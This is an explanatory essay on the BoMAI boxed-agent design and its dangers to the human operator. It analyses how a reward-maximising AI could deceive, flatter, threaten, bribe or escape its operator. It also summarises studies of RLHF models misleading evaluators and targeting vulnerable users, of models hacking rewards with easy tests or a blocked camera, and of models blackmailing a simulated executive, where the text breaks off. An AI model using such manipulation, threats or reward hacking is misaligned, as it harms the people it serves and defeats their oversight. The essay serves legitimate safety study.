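# The human operator sealed in a room with a boxed AI agent: manipulation, welfare and exit

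## The sealed room, the agent and the person who gives the rewards

Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI, is a theoretical design for a highly capable AI agent that works in a sealed room with one person, called the operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator reads it, types replies and scores the agent's work with numbers. Opening the door ends the session and the scoring. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) introduced the design, and *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), by the same authors, restated it more fully. The design is meant to give the agent no reason to seek power over the world outside the room. The authors' proof does not settle whether the operator is safe with such an agent.

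### Why an agent would take over its own reward

BoMAI is a reinforcement learner. Such an agent acts, receives an observation and a number (the reward), and learns to act in whatever way brings in the most reward. People who want a task done set it up so that doing the task earns high reward. This works well enough with weak agents, but it works only as long as doing the task is the best available way to get reward. An agent able to gain control of the computer, and of the people who might interfere with it, could set its reward to the maximum and keep it there permanently. It would then have no reason to do the task. Cohen and colleagues insist that this would not be a malfunction, because the agent's directive is to maximise reward and taking control of the reward achieves that.

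Their clearest example is AIXI, an earlier theoretical agent of Hutter's. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about how its actions lead to observations and rewards, and gives more probability to those that predict well. One hypothesis is that its reward depends on which key somebody presses on a certain computer. This is true, so the evidence will probably come to favour it. AIXI's best plan would then be the one that most reliably gets the right key pressed for the rest of its existence. If taking over the world would achieve that, and there is a workable way to do it, AIXI would find it and carry it out. Under Omohundro's more general Instrumental Convergence Thesis, an agent with almost any goal is likely to pursue power, because power makes goals easier to reach.

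Cohen and colleagues think no designer can close every loophole in the reward channel against an agent that might gain arbitrary power, so they try to remove the agent's incentive to tamper with it. BoMAI tries to maximize only the reward from its current session, or episode. It cannot affect the outside world until the door opens, and opening the door ends the episode. By the time any scheme outside the room could succeed, the operator has already given all the rewards that the agent was trying to collect.

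### One episode, from lock to door

An operator starts the episode and the door locks. The computer has no connection to the outside and runs a formally verified operating system, meaning one that has been mathematically proved correct. The room has to block every known channel by which information could escape, so the papers sketch a glass enclosure within layers of vacuum and concrete.

The episode consists of *m* timesteps. At each timestep, the agent prints a string of limited length. The operator reads it, types back a string that becomes the agent's observation, and enters a reward between 0 and 1.

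The operator can press a button to open the door. The software then completes the episode before the door opens: each remaining timestep gets a reward of 0 and an empty observation. Suppose an episode has 100 timesteps and the operator, who has given full marks throughout, presses the button after the sixtieth. The agent's total is 60, and it has lost 40 points that it could have had if the operator had stayed. A time limit also applies, which Cohen and colleagues add "just to ensure it does not last forever". Once the episode is complete the operator may leave, and the door stays unlocked until an operator begins another one. (An early draft also had the operator sometimes take an amnesia-inducing drug on the way out, a step that Cohen (2019), in the forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, marked as no longer required in a later edit.)

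The design needs another person, the mentor, who is easily confused with the operator. In most episodes BoMAI chooses its own text, but throughout an exploratory episode the mentor chooses it, while the operator replies and scores as usual. The early draft called the mentor the explorer and put her in a sealed room too, which she could leave only when the operator left.

BoMAI relies on a human mentor to explore because a sufficiently curious agent is dangerous. In the discussion under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen remarked that the cleverer exploration methods he had considered would have the agent try killing everyone to check whether that produced high reward, which a human mentor won't do. BoMAI calls on the mentor with a probability proportional to how much it expects to learn from doing so (capped at 1), and since it starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, that probability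 shrinks towards zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent eventually collects at least as much reward per episode as it would by following the mentor, provided that its initial hypotheses include the true ones about the world and the mentor. They note that people satisfied with its performance could then dismiss the mentor.

The operator's job does not fade in this way, since somebody or something has to supply the rewards. A program could do it for simple tasks, but nobody knows how to write one that scores a good argument or a promising research agenda. The designers want a human judge for such work. In one of their examples, an expert in cancer research asks BoMAI for a research plan and rewards it according to how plausible the plan looks. The human is there to widen the range of tasks that the agent can be rewarded for. The designers state that "Having a human in the loop is not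 a safety measure", so the safety argument does not depend on the operator being vigilant.

### What the agent maximises

At the start of episode *i*, BoMAI picks the single world-model that its experience so far makes most probable. A world-model is a hypothesis about how the agent's outputs lead to observations and rewards. The agent then follows the policy that would earn the most reward in that episode if the world-model were correct:

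$$\pi_i^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\hat{\nu}^{(i)}}\left[\,\sum_{j=0}^{m-1} r_{(i,j)} \;\middle|\; h_{<i}\right]$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| $i$ | the number of the current episode |
| $j$ | the timestep within the episode, counted from 0 |
| $m$ | the number of timesteps in an episode |
| $r_{(i,j)}$ | the reward at timestep $j$ of episode $i$, between 0 and 1 |
| $h_{<i}$ | the history: all text, replies and rewards from before episode $i$ |
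| $\pi$ | a policy, meaning a rule for choosing the next text given the history |
| $\hat{\nu}^{(i)}$ | the most probable world-model at the start of episode $i$ |
| $\mathbb{E}$ | the expected value, if the agent follows $\pi$ and the world behaves as $\hat{\nu}^{(i)}$ predicts |
| $\arg\max_{\pi}$ | the set of policies for which that expected value is highest |
| $\pi_i^*$ | the policy that BoMAI follows in episode $i$ when it is not exploring |

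BoMAI is called "myopic" because the sum stops at the last timestep of the current episode. The agent remembers earlier episodes and learns from them, but it gives no weight to reward in later ones. The formula also has no term for whether an answer is correct or how the operator is feeling. These affect the agent's choices only if they affect the rewards it expects to receive.

### Unambitious agents and benign world-models

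Cohen and colleagues call an agent unambitious when pushing the outside world in a particular direction doesn't help it reach its goal. In the sealed room, this is true as a matter of cause and effect. That isn't enough, because BoMAI plans with a learned world-model, which can be wrong about cause and effect even if all its predictions so far have been correct.

Their example is a pair of world-models. In one, the reward is the number that the operator gives. In the other, it is the number stored in the computer's memory. The two numbers are always equal as long as nobody tampers with the memory, so the agent cannot tell from ordinary experience which model is right. But the models can lead to very different behaviour. An agent planning with the memory model might gain by tricking the operator into leaving the room and starting some process that ends with somebody overwriting the memory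 cell. That agent has an ambition in the outside world, even though its predictions have been perfect and its room is sealed.

The papers separate the two hypotheses by defining a benign world-model. The definition uses a real-world quantity *F* that has a value between 0 and 1 at every timestep. A world-model "models" *F* if, for every possible sequence of actions, the rewards it predicts have exactly the same probabilities as the real values of *F*. Maximising reward inside the world-model is then the same as maximising *F* in the world. The world-model is benign if it models an *F* whose value in episode *i* does not causally descend from any outside event that descends from the agent's actions in that episode. "The number the operator gives" meets this condition because the operator gives it before the door opens, but "the number in memory a year from now" does not.

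BoMAI's starting probabilities favour benign world-models by penalizing the memory they use during an episode. Each world-model is a program with two memories. One is unlimited but can be used only between episodes, and the other has a fixed size and is all the program can use during an episode. Since the room is sealed, an accurate program can treat the outside world as frozen while the door is shut and catch up on events afterwards. A program in which the episode's reward depends on outside events has to simulate them during the episode, which takes more of the fixed-size memory. Each extra unit of within-episode memory multiplies a program's starting probability by a constant β between 0 and 1, so a smaller β means a harsher penalty.

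Whether this is enough depends on what Cohen and colleagues call the Space Requirements Assumption. In plain words: any world-model that is not benign, and that nevertheless predicts almost perfectly under the agent's actual behaviour, needs more within-episode memory than a world-model that is simply true. Given this, they prove the Eventual Benignity theorem:

$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} P\left[\text{from some episode onwards, } \hat{\nu}^{(i)} \text{ is always benign}\right] = 1$$

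Designers can bring the probability that BoMAI settles permanently on benign world-models as close to 1 as they like by making the memory penalty harsh enough. This is because the most probable world-model eventually predicts almost perfectly and, under a harsh penalty, very probably ends up using no more memory than the truth does. By the assumption, no non-benign world-model can do both, so the one BoMAI uses must be benign.

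The argument depends almost entirely on the assumption, and the evidence for it is thin so far. Cohen and colleagues looked at ten environments on a public leaderboard for reinforcement learners. For each, they took the smallest neural network among the entrants that scored above the median and used the width of its largest hidden layer as a proxy for memory. Larger environments tended to have wider networks. A simple car-on-a-hill task with a two-dimensional state had a width of 20, and the two tasks with 24-dimensional states had widths of 400 and 1,600. But those last two widths differ fourfold even though the states have the same number of dimensions, and people entering a leaderboard have little reason to make their networks as small as possible. A closer test of the assumption would compare an environment with a second one that contains it, but the researchers had found no data for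 that. They present their figures as a sign that the assumption can be tested, and they say the matter is not settled.

The theorem also covers only the long run, and it gives no episode number after which the operator can count on a benign world-model. For the time before that, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent should learn very early that opening the door means no more reward, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. They add that mentor-led episodes could drill this lesson in. The argument seems plausible, but they call it "hand-waving".

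Nobody has built BoMAI, and nobody could build it in its exact form. For the proofs to apply, the true description of the world must be among the agent's hypotheses, so the agent would have to simulate the entire world alongside a vast number of alternatives. Its inventors call it "wildly intractable" and compare it to minimax, an idealised method for playing games that came long before practical game-playing programs. Because the agent has never been built, any conclusion about what would happen to an operator in the room with it has to come from reasoning about the design or from experiments with other systems.

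Wei Dai, a commenter on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, won a small prize from Cohen for objecting to the paper's use of the word "benign". Dai pointed out that an agent that met the definition would still hack the operator's mind to get maximum reward if it could. Cohen agreed that "there is no guarantee about what happens to the operator", and in May 2019 he replaced "benign" with "unambitious" in the paper's title, though the formal definition of a benign world-model kept the old word. That definition rules out a chain of causes running from the agent's text to an event outside the room and from there to a reward in the same episode. It allows any chain that stays inside the room, running from the agent's text to the operator's beliefs, wishes or fears and then to the number the operator types, whatever it does to the operator.

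## Why the agent may deceive the operator to earn reward

BoMAI maximises its reward, which is whatever number the operator types. If the operator types 0.9, the agent's total rises by 0.9, whether the operator chose that number because the answer was correct, because they failed to notice it was false, or because the agent talked them into being generous. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that BoMAI has an incentive to provide a convincing solution when an operator asks it to solve a problem, and that the reward favours correct solutions only as far as the operator can recognise them.

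In the discussion under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen conceded that the paper's promise of an agent that would go on doing "whatever task we wanted" was a bit sloppy, because the operator must be able to turn the task into a reward without leaving the room. The operator can reward an answer to a difficult question for sounding plausible, but not for being true. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, complained in the same thread that people would get answers that look good to a human rather than the good answers they needed, and that anyone relying on them would soon fall behind people with less restricted AI advisers.

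A false answer is the simplest way to exploit this gap, but the agent could also influence the operator directly. Manipulation here means changing what a person believes, wants or does by bypassing their judgment. Deception, which causes a false belief, is one form, and coercion by threats is another.

### Three policies in a ten-step episode

Suppose an episode lasts ten timesteps and the operator has asked which of two drugs to test first. The agent has three policies to choose from, with invented figures:

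| Policy | What the agent prints | What the operator types | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | a careful comparison that admits the evidence is weak | 0.6 at each of ten steps | 6.0 |
| Convincing but wrong | a confident, tidy and mistaken case for one drug | 0.85 at each of ten steps | 8.5 |
| Manipulative | two steps spent winning the operator's loyalty, then anything at all | 0.75 at two steps, 1.0 at eight | 9.5 |

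If BoMAI's world-model predicts these totals, BoMAI chooses the manipulative policy. Without that option, it would choose the wrong answer. The honest policy has the lowest total, although the operator would have picked it with full knowledge of all three.

Now put a more skilled operator in the room, an expert who sees the flaw in the confident answer and the merit in the careful one. The honest total might rise to 9.0 and the wrong answer's total fall to 3.0. The manipulative policy still earns 9.5, because knowing a lot about drugs doesn't make a person immune to flattery. To change the agent's choice, the operator also has to be hard to manipulate. Say that manipulation works with probability *p*, and that when it fails the operator notices and the agent's total is only 2.0. If *V* is the best total available without manipulation, the agent manipulates when

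$$9.5\,p + 2.0\,(1-p) > V, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{V - 2.0}{7.5}$$

With the first operator, *V* is 8.5, so manipulation has to work more than 87% of the time to be the better choice. With the expert, *V* is 9.0 and the threshold is 93%. But if the problem is so hard that the agent has no answer the expert would score above 4.0 in total, the threshold drops to 27%. The expert doesn't reward poor work, so a false answer no longer benefits the agent, and manipulation is its only route to a high score. Expertise therefore helps most on problems the agent can solve.

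### How the agent could find a manipulation nobody has tried

The example assumes that BoMAI can predict how much reward manipulation would earn, but it isn't obvious where that prediction would come from. A human mentor does the exploring, and a decent mentor won't try to brainwash the operator as an experiment. Cohen and colleagues prove only that the agent's forecasts become accurate for the mentor's behaviour and its own. Its forecasts about text that neither has ever printed remain untested.

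A world-model has to give a forecast for every possible text, so it extrapolates. Cohen and colleagues rely on this when they speculate that BoMAI would be vastly better than its mentor. They suggest that if the operator provides enough data relevant to cancer, the agent will learn a world-model that predicts the effects of treatments, and can propose groundbreaking research even though the mentor was not good at studying cancer.

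The agent can make the same kind of inference about the operator. Every episode adds to a record of a person's replies and the scores they typed. The record might show that confident phrasing adds 0.05, that a compliment adds a little more late in a long session, and that scores jump after the operator remarks on feeling understood. Some of this evidence could come from the mentor's episodes, since people also distort the truth and give compliments. A program that predicts these scores well must contain some model of what influences the operator, and that model will also make predictions about kinds of flattery that nobody has tried. The agent compares every possible sequence of texts (the number of sequences grows exponentially with the length of the episode, as Christiano noted) and follows the one with the highest predicted total score.

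The agent can come to deceive the operator gradually. Once it has tried mild flattery, flattery is part of its own behaviour, and it gets better at predicting the effects. It then needs to extrapolate only a little to predict the effects of slightly stronger flattery.

However, experience corrects overestimates of reward more reliably than underestimates. If the world-model predicts too much reward for some manipulation, the agent tries it, earns less than predicted, and that world-model loses probability to the others. If it predicts too little, the agent never tries the manipulation and the mistake can last. Christiano pointed to this second case in the thread: a wrong world-model can agree with the true one about everything the agent does, while predicting too little reward for things it doesn't do. The theorems guarantee that BoMAI will eventually do at least as well as the mentor, but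 they don't establish whether it will discover how to manipulate its operator. If the mentor is honest and earns 6.0, the agent will eventually earn at least that much, and the theorems don't restrict how it earns more.

### What the word "benign" left out

Wei Dai objected to the word "benign" because of this freedom, and Cohen retitled the paper in response. Cohen explained that the intuition behind the word was "not existentially dangerous". Dai replied that even this claimed a bit too much, because a hacked operator eventually leaves the room. One commenter proposed "unambitious" as the best alternative they could think of. Another suggestion was "aligned", in the sense of having goals that don't interfere with ours because they don't extend beyond the room. That term would surely have drawn the same objection, since the operator is also in the room and presumably has goals too.

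In the note announcing the new title, Cohen wrote that it used "unambitious" because that was what he had shown formally, but that he still suspected the agent was benign for its entire lifetime. To support the step from unambitious to benign, he pointed readers to the paper's informal argument that designers can fix deception by trial and error.

He also asked Dai how likely it was that hypnosis, or something like it, would be the best way for the agent to get full reward. Dai put it above 90%, provided the episode allowed enough exchanges and long enough answers. Dai was less worried about literal hypnosis than about the agent persuading the operator of a worldview in which being very generous to it seems right. Alternatively, the agent might give a series of answers that feel extremely insightful and make the operator want more. In either case, the operator would feel that their judgment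 was working well, and every sentence they had read might be true. Dai's figure is a guess about an agent that nobody can test, but designers can control the number of exchanges and the length of answers, and he suggested that limiting them would make the system safer.

### Problems harder than hacking the operator

Another commenter in the thread asked why such an agent would ever do anything useful. The commenter argued that once BoMAI has an accurate model of the operator, it will hack the operator whenever it expects a score below 1. On this view, the gradations between 0 and 1 then stop mattering, and the set-up will not solve "any problem which is more difficult than hacking the human operator".

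The commenter is nearly right, but a problem is "difficult" in the relevant sense only if solving it earns reward less reliably than hacking does. Effort doesn't matter, because BoMAI as defined has no penalty for it and computes the best plan however long that takes. If an honest answer would earn the maximum reward of 1 at every step, manipulation cannot score higher, and the agent's definition breaks the tie arbitrarily. If an honest answer would earn any less, the commenter's point holds, even when the answer is correct. An agent that can raise its score from 0.9 to 1 by adding some manipulation to a correct answer will do so.

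Cohen replied that he expected hacking a person to be pretty hard compared with other tasks. If it proved easier, he said, designers could change the set-up until it became very hard, for example by having a second person monitor the operator. He thought they could safely learn this by experience because a mistake here would not be an existential risk.

The commenter did not think this made the design safer. Wireheading means getting reward by seizing control of the reward signal instead of doing the work. The commenter argued that an agent with an easy way to wirehead will never try anything harder, so an operator who is easy to hack keeps the agent harmless and useless. If the operator is hard to hack, another channel may become the easiest, such as manipulating the computer's circuitry to push atoms around. The commenter thought the danger would be greatest with an operator who is hard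 to hack and very reluctant to give the maximum reward, and did not trust a door with a kill switch to contain a superintelligent AI.

Cohen disagreed about where the safety comes from. He thought it comes from the agent having no goals in the outside world, which is true if and only if the box is secure. If the box were not secure, he said, he would agree with the commenter's conclusion. So they mostly disagree about whether the box is secure. An operator who resists manipulation is an improvement if the room is sealed, but if it has an unknown leak, every step that protects the operator makes the leak relatively more attractive to the agent.

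Designers might try to prevent deception by giving the agent the reward it wants. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* argues for considering this with AI systems in general. Some unintended preferences, perhaps most notably a desire for reward, are easy to satisfy, and refusing to satisfy them needlessly turns a system that might have cooperated into an adversary. The argument applies only as long as nobody has caught the AI behaving dangerously, and only if satisfying it doesn't make it less useful. BoMAI would have trouble meeting the last condition. If the operator promises full marks whatever appears on the screen, all three policies in the example earn 10, so the agent has no reason to deceive anyone or to answer the question. If the operator promises full marks unless the agent is caught lying, the agent has a reason to avoid being caught. Cohen doubted that promising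 high reward for meeting a few requirements would rescue a design whose box was insecure.

### Adjusting the design and trying again

The main defence that Cohen and colleagues offer is that deceiving the operator is "not a dangerous failure mode". Designers can therefore tinker until the system works, as they already do with AI systems that misbehave, whereas nobody can tinker with a system whose first failure ends civilisation. They imagine that people eventually discover a fault in some solution that had seemed convincing. A team of operators, who now understand the problem better, goes in to evaluate a new proposal. In the next episode they ask for the best argument that this proposal will fail. If BoMAI persuades them that it is bad, they have learned something that helps them judge the next one, and so on. (The idea borrows from proposals to have AI systems debate each other in front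 of a human judge.)

Dai objected that BoMAI would choose the criticism, like the first answer, for how good it sounds, so the team would need another episode to ask what is wrong with the criticism, and another after that. They would be searching an exponentially large tree of arguments and counterarguments by hand. Cohen agreed that the search was exponential, but he expected operators to become noticeably better at dismissing bad reasoning than good reasoning. Once they had, sound reasoning would be a good way for BoMAI to seem convincing. Dai thought the opposite might happen, because a human judge could have a great many blind spots and the process could lead from one to the next. He didn't see how to tell without a superintelligent AI to test. Cohen later wrote that they never quite reached an agreement.

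The defence seems good for some tasks and poor for others, because it depends on somebody discovering the fault. A laboratory will usually discover that a drug doesn't work. But one question Cohen said he would ask BoMAI was how to make a safe AI without BoMAI's restrictions, and people who built something on a convincing but wrong answer might not get a second attempt. Retries also carry a risk, since each new design might lead to a form of manipulation with worse consequences.

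BoMAI gives no weight to reward in later episodes, so only the prospect of detection before the last timestep deters it from lying. A lie discovered an hour after the door opens does not reduce the reward it is maximizing, whereas a human expert who misleads a client has to worry about being found out later. Discovery can make the next operator harder to fool, and the agent's world-model will account for that in the next episode, but this does not deter the agent in the current one.

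### Rewarding accurate beliefs

Cohen and colleagues also describe a version of BoMAI with a different objective, meant to reduce the chance of deception at the source. They call it "Enlightening-BoMAI", and it receives no reward for its answers. When the conversation is over, the operator reads a description of a hypothetical event and types a credence *c*, meaning the probability they now give to its happening. The agent maximises its expected score under this rule:

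$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} \log c & \text{if the event happens} \\ \log(1-c) & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

If the operator knows nothing and types 0.5, the agent earns −0.69 whether or not the event happens (using natural logarithms). Suppose the agent thinks the event is 80% likely. Its expected score is −0.69 if it leaves the operator at 0.5, −0.93 if it talks them up to 0.99, and −0.50, the best available, if it brings them to exactly 0.8. Under this rule, the agent does best when the operator ends up believing what the agent believes.

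An obvious way for the agent to cheat would be to make the events happen. The design tries to block this by having the agent predict the log of outcomes as a sequence unaffected by anything it prints, so that it does not believe it can rig the log.

Cohen had started from a similar scheme and described in the forum thread how it could go wrong. With a naive scoring rule, the agent might tell the operator that no proposed treatment will work, because most don't. It might also tell an operator who asks how to cure cancer that the question doesn't matter, because there are bigger gaps in their knowledge of economics. Choosing prediction questions related to the operator's own question would help. A more fundamental problem is that the score depends on how accurate the operator's final beliefs are, regardless of how the agent produced them. An agent that could bypass the operator's judgment and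 implant accurate probabilities would score very well. Under this version, the agent has much less reason to deceive than under the original, at least on the questions it expects the operator to face, but no more reason to respect the operator's judgment.

### What trained models have learned from human feedback

Nobody can run BoMAI, but researchers have trained many language models on human approval, and some have tested whether the models learn to get approval they don't deserve. Two of these studies are from 2024 and used models far weaker than today's.

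Wen, Zhong, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method, which adjusts a model towards outputs that people are expected to rate highly. They never asked the models to mislead anybody. The models answered questions about long passages and wrote programs. Human evaluators had between three and ten minutes to decide whether an output was correct, and the researchers compared their verdicts with the known right answers. Training made the models better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as right rose by 24.1 percentage points for the reading questions and by 18.3 for the programs. The evaluators failed as the worked example would lead us to expect, since the training rewarded what looked right to a judge with limited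 time. An operator with a whole episode to check the agent's work might do better.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, by Williams, Carroll, Narang and colleagues (2024), describes models trained on feedback from simulated users in several settings, including therapy-style conversations and help with bookings. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users who would reward it. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. Extra safety training and automated filtering of bad outputs helped in some settings, but in others they backfired and sometimes produced subtler manipulation. The users were programs written to be susceptible, so the study does not measure how easily real people would give in. The selectivity is the more worrying result for BoMAI,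 because a trial run with tough-minded operators might reveal nothing about what the agent would do with a lonely or tired one.

BoMAI's designers hoped that short-sightedness would make it safe, and Farquhar, Varma, Lindner and colleagues (2025) tested a stricter kind of short-sightedness in *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step gets credit for the rewards that come after it, so a model can learn to take a step that is useful only for setting up a later trick. Under MONA, each step gets credit only for its own score, which an overseer sets by judging how good the step looks, including how useful it seems for later. A step earns no extra credit for setting up a trick the overseer doesn't understand.

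Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training led it to write tests so easy that faulty code could pass them. In the second, a model reviewing loan applications learned to hide information in its first step for use in its second. In the third, a simple agent moving around a grid learned to block a camera to collect reward it wasn't supposed to have. MONA prevented these multi-step tricks even though the overseer could not detect them, but it does not prevent a trick that fits into a single step.

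By this standard BoMAI is not very myopic. It ignores later episodes, but within an episode it plans across all *m* timesteps, which could cover hours of conversation. In the worked example, the manipulative policy accepts a reward of 0.75 per step for two steps to get 1.0 per step for the next eight. An agent that maximised only the current step's reward would not do this, because the convincing wrong answer earns 0.85 immediately. So if BoMAI's designers applied MONA's rule to each timestep, or set *m* to 1, they would remove the incentive for slow manipulation, but the agent could no longer plan a conversation. In the example, it would give the convincing wrong answer instead, for a total reward of 8.5.

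Later work delays the feedback on such answers. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluators go wrong because they rate an answer by the results they expect from it, and the answer itself can distort those expectations. When evaluators instead gave feedback after seeing a simulated outcome, this reduced the misalignment that immediate feedback had caused. An operator in BoMAI's room could also use a simulated outcome, if something other than BoMAI produced it. The design prevents the operator from waiting for the real outcome. If the operator left to test the drug and came back to enter the score, the episode's reward would depend on events outside the room, and BoMAI's safety argument holds only if it never does.

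## Threats and bribes against the operator

An operator who sees through false answers and flattery may still give in to fear. BoMAI could print a demand for high rewards and threaten terrible damage outside the room. Cohen and colleagues consider this more serious than deception, because an agent that doesn't care about the outside world would have no incentive to disable the threat. A human blackmailer usually has some reason to stop once the victim pays, such as fear of prison. BoMAI cares about nothing after the episode's last reward, so anything harmful it has already set in motion can continue.

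Cohen and colleagues divide a threat into a demand and a promised consequence. It also needs credibility: the operator has to believe that harm is more likely after a refusal than after payment. Write $q_{\text{refuse}}$ and $q_{\text{pay}}$ for the operator's estimates of those two probabilities, $H$ for how bad the harm would be, and $c$ for the cost of giving in. An operator who simply weighs the costs gives in when

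$$(q_{\text{refuse}} - q_{\text{pay}})\,H > c$$

The agent demands only that the operator type some numbers, so the loss from complying, $c$, is small. It amounts to a wasted session and some misleading scores for the agent to learn from. If the operator values that loss at 1 and the threatened harm at 10,000, complying looks better whenever refusing raises the probability of the harm by more than 0.0001. An operator who reasons this way can therefore give in to a threat they know is far-fetched. The operator avoids this only if the difference in probability is practically zero, or if they refuse threats as a rule, without calculating.

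### Doing nothing in the outside world

Cohen and colleagues give two reasons for thinking that blackmail is not extremely dangerous. The first is that BoMAI can affect the outside world only by getting the operator to be "its agent", knowingly or unknowingly, after leaving the room. A threatened operator could do nothing in the outside world, and then nothing the agent had printed in that episode would have any effect there. They repeated this argument unchanged in 2021.

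Where it works, the argument is strong because it reduces the probability of harm to zero whether or not the operator complies. It rules out crude threats, such as a threat to start a war, because the agent has no army or telephone and the operator can decline to help.

Doing nothing is a weaker defence when the operator could help carry out the threat unknowingly. Suppose the agent prints that one of the ideas from today's session will lead to a disaster, and that it will reveal which one in return for full marks. The operator doesn't know which idea to avoid, so they would have to discard the whole session, including any good research. That loss may be acceptable for one session. If the agent has changed the operator's opinions, those are harder to discard, because the operator may not notice when they are acting on them, and nobody can do nothing for the rest of their life.

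The argument fails if harmful advice has already left the room. Suppose a hospital began a treatment last month on BoMAI's recommendation. Today the agent prints that the treatment has a delayed and fatal effect, and that it will explain the remedy only for full marks. The patients are in danger whatever the operator does next, and doing nothing could be the worst choice. BoMAI would not have planted the flaw for this purpose, since last month it gave no weight to today's rewards. But it remembers its recommendation and can now exploit an honest mistake just as effectively. It could also invent a flaw, if the operator would believe it. The operator's best response is probably to have other people examine the treatment, which means opening the door.

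The argument also assumes that the agent can affect the outside world only through the operator. But if the designers read the transcript afterwards, the agent could threaten to print something the operator has confided, and the operator could not keep it secret by doing nothing.

The agent can carry out a threat to distress the operator without any event outside the room. It might threaten to describe the operator's worst fear in detail, or to persuade them that their life has been worthless. Text alone can do serious harm. Courts have convicted people who used online messages to urge vulnerable strangers to kill themselves. The operator has some protection because the text arrives one limited string at a time, so they can look away or press the button before the next string appears. This works against a threat, which comes before the harm, but not against a distressing string that arrives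 without warning.

Cohen and colleagues' second reason is that threatening an existential catastrophe is probably not BoMAI's most credible option. This seems right, and it supports their claim that the design is unlikely to end civilisation, but it offers the operator less reassurance. An agent choosing the threat most likely to work would pick a plausible one, and the threats it could plausibly carry out from inside a sealed room are mostly small and personal.

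### Whether the agent would carry out a threat

BoMAI makes a threat only if it expects more reward that way. In the ten-step episode from the earlier example, an honest answer earns 0.6 per step, so at the third step the agent expects a total of 4.8 from the eight remaining rewards if it keeps answering honestly. Suppose a threat either frightens the operator into typing 1 at every remaining step, for a total of 8, or makes them open the door, for a total of 0. The agent expects more from the threat if the chance of it working is above 60%. If the agent has nothing useful to offer and expects only 0.1 per step, that threshold drops to 10%.

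If the operator refuses but types 0 for that step and stays, seven rewards remain. A human extortionist might carry out the threat so that the next victim takes it seriously, but BoMAI gives no weight to later episodes. In the discussion under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen described it as a causal decision theorist, meaning that it values an action only for what the action will cause. He added that it makes no difference whether the agent plans all at once or step by step. The agent cannot gain by committing in advance to punish a refusal, because its world-model connects rewards to the text it prints and not to its unspoken intentions.

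Carrying out the threat therefore makes sense only if the agent expects it to earn more over the seven remaining steps than going back to work, which would earn 4.2. Printing the distressing text might break the operator's resistance and earn 7, or drive them out of the room and earn 0. The agent prints it if the chance that the operator gives in is above 60%, and otherwise goes back to work. So an operator who might give in once punished has some reason to take the threat seriously, while one who would certainly leave has very little.

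Cohen agreed in the discussion that an operator could give just one reward, which ends the episode. The agent would then have no turn after the reward in which to punish a refusal or keep a promise. If the designers let the conversation continue after fixing that reward, every continuation would be equally worthless to the agent, so it would have no motive to punish the operator or to spare them. BoMAI's definition breaks ties arbitrarily, so the agent might print the threatened text, an apology or gibberish.

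"Arbitrarily" here means that the theory permits any choice, so a builder could take the easy precaution of always breaking ties in favor of the blank string. In the published design, such a tie occurs whenever the operator presses the button early, because all the remaining timesteps are then worth 0. Formally, the agent still produces a string at each of them, so a builder would also want the screen off.

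The definition has one more gap. The agent chooses its policy to maximize the total reward it expects at the start of the episode. If its world-model gives a refusal a probability of exactly zero, the actions the policy specifies after a refusal don't affect that expected total, so they could be anything. An agent that was certain its threat would succeed could therefore carry it out for no reason if the operator refused. This probably matters little for a world-model that has learned from real people, who often refuse things.

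Most of BoMAI's threats would therefore be bluffs. An operator who understood its objective could work this out in the room, so the agent would have to convince them that it would act against that objective. In this sense, much of the coercion open to BoMAI is a form of deception. A firm habit of leaving at the first threat would also help, because a world-model that predicted the habit would predict that threats bring no reward. Each time an operator gives in, evidence that threats work stays in the history for later episodes.

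### A promised cure

A bribe has the same structure, with a benefit in place of the harm. BoMAI might promise an operator a cure for their sick child in return for full marks. The inequality above still applies if $H$ is the value of the cure and the difference in probability is how much likelier the cure becomes if the operator gives full marks. The operator can't defend against a bribe by doing nothing in the outside world, because that would mean forgoing the cure.

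The agent has no more reason to keep its promise of a cure than to carry out a threat. A cure that only sounds convincing earns the agent as much reward as a real one. The operator can ask to see the cure before giving the reward, but this is the ordinary arrangement and has the same weakness.

A bribe can do harm even when the agent delivers what it promised. Suppose the designers wanted a judgment on a plan for safer batteries, and the operator types 1 at every step for the sake of the child. The scores no longer measure the plan, and BoMAI learns from them that personal favours earn high scores. The operator may also not feel that they have given in, whereas a person under threat at least knows that something is wrong.

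Bribes are also less risky for the agent to try. Take the same point in the ten-step episode, with eight rewards to come. An operator who turns down a bribe might type 0 for that step and then carry on as before, so the agent still earns 4.2. If the bribe works with probability $p$, it is worth offering when

$$8p + 4.2\,(1-p) > 4.8, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > 0.16$$

A threat needed a success rate above 60% because the operator who refused it walked out. The figures are invented, but the difference between threats and bribes should hold for any operator who finds a bribe less alarming, which is probably most people. Designers who train operators to leave when the agent threatens them might want the same rule for private offers. Such offers would be hard to recognise, since a helpful remark about an operator's sick child may be a bribe or may simply be helpful.

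### Language models that blackmailed a simulated executive

In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of experiments on blackmail by language models. Anthropic's researchers placed 16 models from several developers in simulated companies. In the best-known scenario, a model reads company email showing that an executive is about to replace it and is having an affair. The researchers had given the model a harmless business goal and had not asked it to blackmail anyone.

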